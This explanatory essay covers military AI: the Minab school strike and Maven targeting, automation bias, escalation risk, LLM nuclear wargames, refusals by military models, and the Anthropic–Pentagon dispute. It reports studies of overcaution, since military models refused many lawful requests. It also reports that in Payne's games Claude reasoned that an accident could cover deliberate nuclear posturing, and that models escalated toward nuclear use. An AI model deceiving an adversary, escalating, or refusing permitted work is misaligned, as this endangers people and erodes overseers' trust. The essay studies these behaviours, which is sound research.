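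The best-supported explanation is an old intelligence record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. One of CNN's sources called the cause "obviously old info". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data. A person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target.

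The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), lists excessive trust in AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and satellite images that nobody had updated in time. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. US Central Command, which ran the war, received the investigators' findings in April. An official told Egypt Independent that further examination of failures going back years had delayed their release. Until the Pentagon publishes the findings, the claims about Maven rest on journalists' accounts.

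David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry. Some early coverage blamed Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. None of these accounts contains evidence that Claude selected the school.

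The March and September explanations are compatible. People may have failed to update the record, and Maven may then have turned it into a recommendation that others trusted too much. In either case, human approval would have added little if the approver saw only the old record. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military, even though public satellite images showed the new walls and entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked to compare old and new images.

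The dispute over speed reached Congress on 16 September, when witnesses at a Washington hearing said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An approver who takes more time but consults the same file has not authenticated anything. If the reports about Minab are right, more time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to look at a new image.

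### Evidence that the tools reduce harm

Supporters reply that people without such software also make terrible mistakes, and there is plenty of evidence for that. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes authorising fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. That conclusion was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting machines decide.

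Trusting a machine too little can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues argue that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification by Aegis before shooting down Flight 655. The official investigation concluded only that Aegis had provided accurate data, but on either account the crew would have done better to trust the system more.

Evidence that targeting software has reduced civilian harm is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that, with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000 support staff. This is good evidence of efficiency but does not measure harm to civilians. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that the time saved would ideally go to matters such as compliance with the law of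 war. Commanders can also use it to strike more targets.

Other figures point the opposite way. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for a fast-moving technology. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars finds that civilian harm rose after US forces introduced early military AI in Somalia, and sees no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase does not establish that Maven caused the harm, because other aspects of the campaign may have changed at the same time.

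The tools are easier to justify for checking targets than for producing them. In the earlier example, suppose separate software flags 60 percent of the 100 errors, the officers reject every flagged error, and they catch 30 percent of the rest. Wrong strikes then fall from 70 to 28. But if the software and the officers tend to catch the same errors, the software may catch few that the officers would have missed. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Whether this helps will depend on whether the software uses newer images or the same database.

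### Designing a review that can fail a target

The most useful change is to give the officer evidence that the nominating software did not supply. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that such platforms can already flag the age of their data and prompt further checks, including a search for recent images. A military could go further and block approval of any fixed target until someone has compared an old image with a new one. At the river, the officer could do the equivalent by checking live video from a second angle or calling the scouts.

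Officers could also record their own identification before they see the software's label. This would show how often the software changed an officer's mind, and whether the changes were improvements. It would not stop officers from deferring, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. More detail removed the Israeli personnel's distrust of software, which is desirable only if they had trusted it too little. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the system's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was correct and less when it was not. However, for a building like the one at Minab,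 a program could display high confidence that it had matched a record without showing that the record was ten years old.

A cap on tempo protects review time. In the table above, requiring at least ten minutes per target would reduce wrong strikes in 12 hours from 252 to 29. It would also leave 2,592 valid targets unreviewed, some of which might be missile launchers about to fire. Commanders could exempt urgent defence but keep the cap for buildings, which don't move. When nominations arrive faster than the cap allows, commanders should add reviewers or shorten the list.

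Recording reasons is worth the effort if the reasons are hard to copy. An officer might have to name one piece of evidence from outside the nomination and one observation that would have made them refuse. For a tank at the river, the entry might read "scouts saw it fire at 14:10; would refuse if any red cross were visible". An inspector can check that against the scouts' log, but an entry that says only "confirmed military target" contains nothing to check.

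The most direct test is to plant errors in the queue. The unit adds false nominations, such as a school with an outdated label or a converted ambulance, along with valid targets whose status it has confirmed, and calculates the judgement score from both. A separate program must prevent any approval of a planted target from reaching a weapon. The errors should resemble real ones, because officers who catch a bus labelled as a tank may still miss a fence that went up after the last survey.

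Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The brigade should run the test in rehearsals, because its officer cannot spare attention for false alarms during a six-hour fight. A headquarters that handles hundreds of nominations a day could run it continuously. If officers reject planted errors no more often than valid targets, their approval adds no judgement, and the brigade should assess the system's risk as if the software selected targets alone.

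## Judging the risk of escalation between states

A brigade can search its own logs to find out whether an officer, a program or a jammer caused a strike, but a foreign government usually sees only the damage. Suppose false position signals lead one of the river munitions across a border, where it destroys a neighbouring state's guard post. The neighbour's leaders must decide, perhaps within minutes, whether someone ordered the attack, and a wrong guess could start a war.

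### Inferring whether someone ordered a strike

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the neighbour should conclude. If D means that the other side ordered an attack and S is the strike, the chance that the strike was deliberate is

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose that before the strike the neighbour saw a 10 percent chance of a deliberate attack, and that it would have a 90 percent chance of seeing a strike like this if the other side had ordered one. If accidents produce such a strike 1 percent of the time when nobody has ordered an attack, the result is

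0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 91 percent

If accidents produce one 10 percent of the time, the second term in the denominator rises to 0.09, and the result falls to 50 percent. The damage and the earlier suspicion are the same in both cases, and only the accident record of the other side's machines differs.

This doubt can calm a crisis. Suppose the neighbour thinks that retaliating for an accident would be twice as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered. It should retaliate only if the chance of a deliberate attack is above 67 percent, so it would hold back in the second case. But an aggressor can exploit this doubt by ordering the strike and blaming the software. Once governments expect this, they will be more suspicious from the start, and the calming effect disappears.

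| Chance of an attack, before the strike | Chance of such an accident | Chance that the strike was deliberate | Response under the 67 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% | Retaliate |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | Wait |
| 30% | 10% | 79% | Retaliate |

The neighbour also has to know the accident rate. If it believes the rate is 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, it will be 91 percent sure of an attack when the true probability is 50 percent. Armed forces have reasons to hide their failures. Rivals may also find it harder to judge each other's capabilities as those capabilities move into software, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Horowitz and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

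A second strike is normally strong evidence that a state intended to attack. If accidents are independent and each has a 10 percent chance, a second strike raises the probability of a deliberate attack from 50 to about 90 percent. But if one bad update sent both munitions over the border, the second strike gives the neighbour almost no new evidence, and a government that treats a salvo as proof of an order will mistake the accident for an attack.

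An apology is weak evidence too, because a guilty government would also offer one. Grounding its remaining munitions would be more convincing, because that would hamper an attack. Suppose an innocent government would do this 80 percent of the time and an attacker 20 percent. Seeing it would lower the neighbour's estimate of the probability that the other government is an attacker from 50 to 20 percent.

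### Machines that answer machines

These calculations assume that someone has time to think. The CNAS paper describes a fear among Chinese and American writers that combat could become too fast for people to control. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". An army that keeps people involved in decisions may lose to one that doesn't, so both sides may remove people even if neither wants to. A stray shot or a misidentified ship could then set off a series of automatic responses before any leader knows.

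Qi (2026), of Peking University, makes a similar argument in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, and expects the danger to grow with the level of command. At the tactical level, the effects of a machine's error are fairly contained, though they can spread. Across a theatre of war, software could act too fast for commanders to keep up, or tempt them to escalate an isolated incident. At the strategic level, better surveillance might let one side find the other's hidden nuclear forces, which would give the weaker side a reason to use them before losing them.

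Speed is most dangerous when each strike provokes more than one in return. Suppose, with invented figures, that each round of automatic replies takes 30 seconds and leaders need ten minutes to intervene, so 20 rounds can happen first. If each strike provokes 0.8 replies on average, the exchange dies out after a total of about five strikes, however fast the machines are. If each provokes 1.25 replies, the twentieth round alone contains about 87 strikes. Leaders who could intervene within a minute would stop that exchange after two rounds, while each round still had fewer than two strikes.

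Designers can therefore reduce the danger without slowing the machines down. They could let each unit return fire once and then wait for a person to decide. An enemy might exploit this by firing a second salvo, so the rule should exempt weapons that only shoot down incoming missiles. A CNAS (2022) commentary noted that American and Chinese nuclear command systems still required a human decision, but that shipboard defences, which could be involved in a naval confrontation, did not.

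The best-known wargame on this question is from 2020 and is described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by the American research organisation RAND. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, and players also changed the systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. But this was a single game, and its players had to imagine how the machines would behave. It makes the argument that speed can cause unintended escalation more plausible, but provides no estimate of how often this would happen.

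### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Uncrewed weapons may also make crises easier to contain, because a government can accept the loss of a machine more easily than the death of a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

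The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals played through the same crisis, but the opponent shot down a drone in some sessions and a crewed aircraft in others. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment supported the result. This design is a stronger test of the idea than RAND's because it isolates the effect of having a crew aboard.

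But governments may take more risks when they have less to lose, as the CNAS paper warns. Suppose a country loses four crewed aircraft a year near a rival's coast, and each loss has a 30 percent chance of causing a clash, for an average of 1.2 clashes a year. Switching to drones might cut the chance per loss to 10 percent, but if the country then sends so many that it loses 20 a year, the average rises to two. The restraint also applies only to the loss of the machine. If the stray munition at the border kills six guards, their government is unlikely to respond more calmly just because the munition had no pilot.

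Leaders might remove human control on purpose to make a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed more credible because they left people less able to back out. The surveys measured reactions to an imagined crisis, but they suggest a reason to automate that is unrelated to speed and that better communications would not remove.

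### Language models as national leaders

In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, each of five language models played all eight imaginary countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, was the worst.

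The models' individual choices were less alarming than those results suggest. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. The scoring weighted those outliers heavily. A nuclear action added 60 points, while each of the most peaceful actions subtracted two, so it took 30 of those to cancel one nuclear action.

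Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and found that simple changes made a large difference.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add 50 words on escalation theory | Not much lower | 8% |
| Ask for a strategy that balances aims against unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reduce the randomness of the output to almost zero | 3.33 | 48% |
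| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last change, the model stopped choosing nuclear actions. It had rarely chosen them before, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six in all ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a country can lower its score by giving in to every demand. If 50 words can make a model escalate less, a careless or hostile prompt might also make it escalate more.

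Only one of these experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), compared models with people. It used a two-move wargame between the United States and China that national security experts had also played. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Whether the models were more aggressive than the experts depended partly on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked what a team would do. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences, which makes them poor stand-ins for a particular foreign leader.

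### Payne's crisis games

Payne, of King's College London, ran longer contests in which the models had to judge each other's intentions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. On each turn, both sides wrote an assessment, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They chose their actions secretly and at the same time, from about 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

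Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident, so the opponent had to infer intent from the move. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the models sometimes tried to benefit from them. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, because the opponent would see both moves as a single strategy.

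The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games.

| Share of its games in which a model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

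GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident in the simulation escalated its choice, though those choices were already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear threats or strikes.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought the model cautious. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

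The rules also rewarded aggression. Every game had a winner, players in some scenarios were told that their opportunity might not return, and one leader's profile included a taste for risk. No people played the same games, so it is unclear how much more often the models resorted to nuclear weapons than human players would have. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and values them mainly as a way to study how models reason.

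### From a game to advice in a crisis

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model for options than to let it command a country. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this use. It gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and asked which of five actions a real nuclear-armed state should take. The Chinese model ERNIE recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23 percent. Across all eight models, almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers.

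GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to the other study's single questions. Part of the gap comes from the length of the games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2 percent chance on each of 16 independent turns would give a 28 percent chance of nuclear use over a whole game. The rest of the gap probably reflects the set-up of the games, including an opponent who retaliates and a requirement that one side win. Neither percentage predicts how often the model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

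The models' inconsistency is more relevant to real advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same model the same question, and one could be advised to choose a nuclear option and the other a non-nuclear one. Each might assume the model would always give the answer they received.

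The models' advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when North Korea was asking and about 10 percent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. But an analyst who used such a model to guess a rival's intentions might get only the rival's reputation and no new evidence about the current crisis. Jensen and colleagues also report that Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found some models much less likely to recommend a strike when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

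Newer models have since replaced most of those in these experiments. A headquarters that wants to use a model should test the version it plans to use with its own prompts, run each question many times and show officers the spread of answers. The most informative experiment would give human staffs the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers and recommend collecting them.

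### Marking machines and setting rules for encounters

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other without limiting their forces. One option is to mark uncrewed craft or have them announce by radio when they are operating autonomously. A rival that sees a marked vessel swerve towards it has more reason to suspect a fault and can keep its distance. But an enemy can also use the marking to identify craft it can attack without killing anyone, and an aggressor can blame a deliberate act by a marked craft on a fault. Outsiders can't check which mode the software is in, so a marking is most informative on craft that can't switch modes.

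States can also agree how their craft should behave when they meet. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for warships in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the CNAS paper lists among Cold War efforts to avoid miscalculation. A version for uncrewed craft could set a minimum distance and ban them from aiming weapons radar at another state's vessels. If craft normally stay 500 metres apart, one that comes within 50 metres is clearly behaving abnormally, and the other side can ask about it before anyone fires.

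Rules like these are easier to put into code than the guidance a human captain might receive, such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre used this example in the 2021 CNAS paper and said that no machine could understand it. Language models now follow orders far better, but restraint in a stand-off depends heavily on unstated judgements, and the models did worst on these in MA-Bench.

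### Hotlines and the September 2026 agreement

A hotline lets one government supply the evidence that the other lacks. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) contains proposals by Melanie Sisson, an American at the Brookings Institution, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang warns that a defensive program might respond automatically to suspicious network activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The hotline would let a government explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

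Qi would use such a channel more narrowly, to establish whether an anomaly is real, faked, contained or spreading, rather than to settle blame or resolve the crisis. Each side would quickly send a few facts, such as the time, the affected sector, any signs of spoofing and any steps taken to contain the problem. Sending these facts is better than a bare denial because the other side can check some of them against its own sensors. In the border case, the brigade's government could send the munition's last known position and the time contact was lost.

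AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline will work, because Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Qi's short list of facts might help, as long as both governments authorise duty officers in advance to send it without a political decision.

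After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that China and the United States would create a channel for "AI-related incidents" and hold talks in November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the White House described the same channel as one for "SI incidents", where SI means superintelligence. The two descriptions may not cover the same events, since a stray munition is an AI-related incident but would hardly count as one involving superintelligence.

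Such a case might instead fall under a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which the governments have agreed to sign, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert. Lonergan stresses that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI.

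### Keeping the nuclear decision human

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. If rivals believe these commitments, a government cannot plausibly blame its software for a nuclear launch, even if it is tempted to try.

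The 2024 statement covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. If software mistakes a satellite launch for an attack and a president personally orders a launch in response, the decision is still under human control in the statement's sense. Qi similarly argues that AI enters strategic systems at many places, so the problem extends beyond who orders a launch.

The Brookings proposals go further. Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit bans on AI deciding alone to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson's wording leaves unclear who initiates an attack when defensive software strikes back automatically. One government might say the intruder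 did, and the other that the software did. A useful agreement would explicitly cover automatic counterattacks.

Neither government has endorsed these proposals, though parts of them match positions Beijing already holds. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Qi writes that Beijing wants military AI to stay under human control and favours broadly accepted rules under the United Nations. The Chinese account of the September summit states that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader but less specific than the nuclear statement.

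The two countries may mean different things by "human control". Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that neither can use the phrase to justify a different level of autonomy. Experts from both countries have tried to write a common glossary, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that they had not finished it and that the American list of terms omitted "meaningful human control".

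Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons. A promise to keep humans in charge is a comparatively small commitment because it doesn't require any state to give up warheads. Traditional arms control is in poor shape, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

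A commitment to human control over nuclear launches is also hard to check. Stokes (2025), of CNAS, urged Washington and Beijing to bring in the other nuclear powers and work out how to implement and verify it. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but they cannot see from outside whether a launch order needs a person's consent. Each government could show the other a procedure in which two officers must confirm an order through separate equipment. That would be some evidence of human control over the launch, though not over the warning that prompted it.

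## Guarding against harmful orders and outside control of the model

People who promise to keep humans in charge of weapons are assuming that those humans mean well. If a commander ordered an attack on ambulances, a human crew might refuse, but munitions designed to follow every order would carry it out.

### The argument against perfectly obedient forces

Several recent papers apply this worry to whole armies. They start from the fact that rulers need other people to use force for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this restrains a government. It cannot do too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from, and those soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. If AI takes over much of their work, both restraints weaken. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a dictator suppresses uprisings with an army and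 police force of drones and robots designed for total loyalty. The danger extends beyond existing dictatorships. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI might manage one alone.

However, human soldiers often obey unlawful orders too. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, though some refused to shoot and a helicopter crew rescued a few.

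Refusal offers more protection against orders that need many people to carry them out. Suppose a coup needs 15 of an army's 20 units, and each unit decides independently. If each has a 60 percent chance of obeying, the coup gets enough units only 13 percent of the time. If each has a 90 percent chance, it gets enough 99 percent of the time, almost the same as with machines that always obey. If a massacre needs only one willing unit, whoever orders it will almost certainly find one in either case. Real units also watch what the others do, so they are more likely to all obey or all refuse than these figures suggest.

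Automation therefore removes soldiers' ability to refuse orders, a safeguard that matters more against seizures of power than against crimes one brigade could commit. The safeguard is weak in an army that already obeys almost every order, but it may still be worth keeping, both at home and in adversaries' armies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might sensibly insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, because a machine pursuing military objectives would have no compassion. It then asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience.

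### Machines that refuse

Designers could instead build the machine itself to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal borrows from the law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also favours loyalty to the user except where an action would break the law, but it objects to developers putting their own idea of harmlessness ahead of the user's interests. By this standard, a munition could properly refuse to strike an ambulance, but a planning program should not refuse to plan a lawful attack just because its developer opposes war.

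Another difference between a machine's refusal and a soldier's is that the machine's originates with its developers. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which discusses when machines should override instructions, notes that the machines in its examples disobey their users, not their developers. Building in refusals therefore gives whoever trained the weapon some authority over it.

Current language models refuse many lawful requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The best model answered 66.7 percent and the worst 1.5 percent. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and the veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the figures are not refusal rates for ordinary military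 work. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test of language models, found that refusals were rare, with Qwen 3 Next 80B, for example, refusing 1.7 percent of questions. But the refusals tended to fall on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees.

These tests measure how often models refuse proper requests, but not whether a model would refuse a criminal order, which is the reason for building in refusals. A useful test would mix lawful and unlawful orders and compare how often the model refuses each, much as planted errors are used to test an officer's judgement.

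Because unlawful orders are rare, most of the orders that even an accurate machine refused would be lawful. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the machine refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it will refuse about one unlawful order and 100 lawful ones. Now suppose it refuses only orders that seem flagrantly unlawful, so that it refuses half of the unlawful orders but only one in 10,000 lawful ones. Out of 20,000 orders, it will refuse about one unlawful order and two lawful ones.

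The narrower rule misses half of the crimes, but soldiers could tolerate it. They would probably switch off a machine that refused 100 proper orders for every criminal one. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong refusal would do. A staff officer can do the work by hand if a planning program refuses to answer, but if a munition refuses to hit a tank while the link is down, the tank may cross the river and kill people on the near bank.

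### Four designs

| Design | Who sets the rules | What happens if the commander orders strikes on ambulances | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full obedience | The chain of command | The munitions strike | Nothing in the machine stops a criminal commander |
| Refusal of clearly unlawful orders | Whoever specifies and trains the refusals, which could be the company, the armed forces or the legislature | The munitions hold fire if they recognise the ambulances | Wrong refusals, which an enemy can also provoke with false markings |
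| Several people must authorise | The law or military regulations that name the posts | The strike needs the consent of an officer outside the brigade | Delay, and officers who all answer to the same person |
| Records that nobody can erase | A court or inspector outside the unit | The munitions strike, and investigators can prove who gave the order | The evidence comes too late for the victims |

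A military AI system can fully obey the chain of command without obeying every order. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as the people through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". An order to attack ambulances arguably falls outside that definition, but a munition that checks only whether an authorised officer gave the order cannot distinguish it from a lawful one.

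Requiring several signatures helps only if the signatories are independent. If three officers each decide independently and have a 50 percent chance of approving a criminal order, all three will approve it one time in eight. If the commander picked them for their loyalty, all three will almost certainly approve it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that governments have long divided armed power among rival forces to make coups harder, but argues that dividing control of computer systems works only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. For example, if the brigade, the air force and the defence ministry can each recall the munitions, but all three recall signals pass through one company's servers, whoever controls those servers can block them all.

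Permanent records deter commanders who expect to face a court, but they do much less to deter someone who is taking over the government and will soon appoint the judges.

For the munitions at the river, a combination of measures makes sense. The armed forces could publish a short list of refusals taken directly from the law of war, such as refusing to fire on a visible red cross. Changing the list would require the signature of a second officer from outside the brigade, and an inspector would hold a copy of the records. These measures would not stop a commander who had the software relabel ambulances as tanks, although the records might expose the change. Armed systems used inside the country need stronger protection because a coup would happen there. For these systems, at least one of the required signatures should come from outside the armed forces.

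### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went to court over who sets a model's limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began and treats most of the facts as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the Pentagon used its model.

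In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If the company refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

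Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

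A supply chain risk is normally something like a foreign supplier that might hide a back door in a router. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Parloff, who covered the California case for the legal site Lawfare, notes that Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction there that month. In Washington, D.C., the appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

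| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A provision from 2010 on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon won by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its public criticism | The Pentagon had good grounds to see Claude as a security risk |
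| Effect | The court set aside the designation | The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

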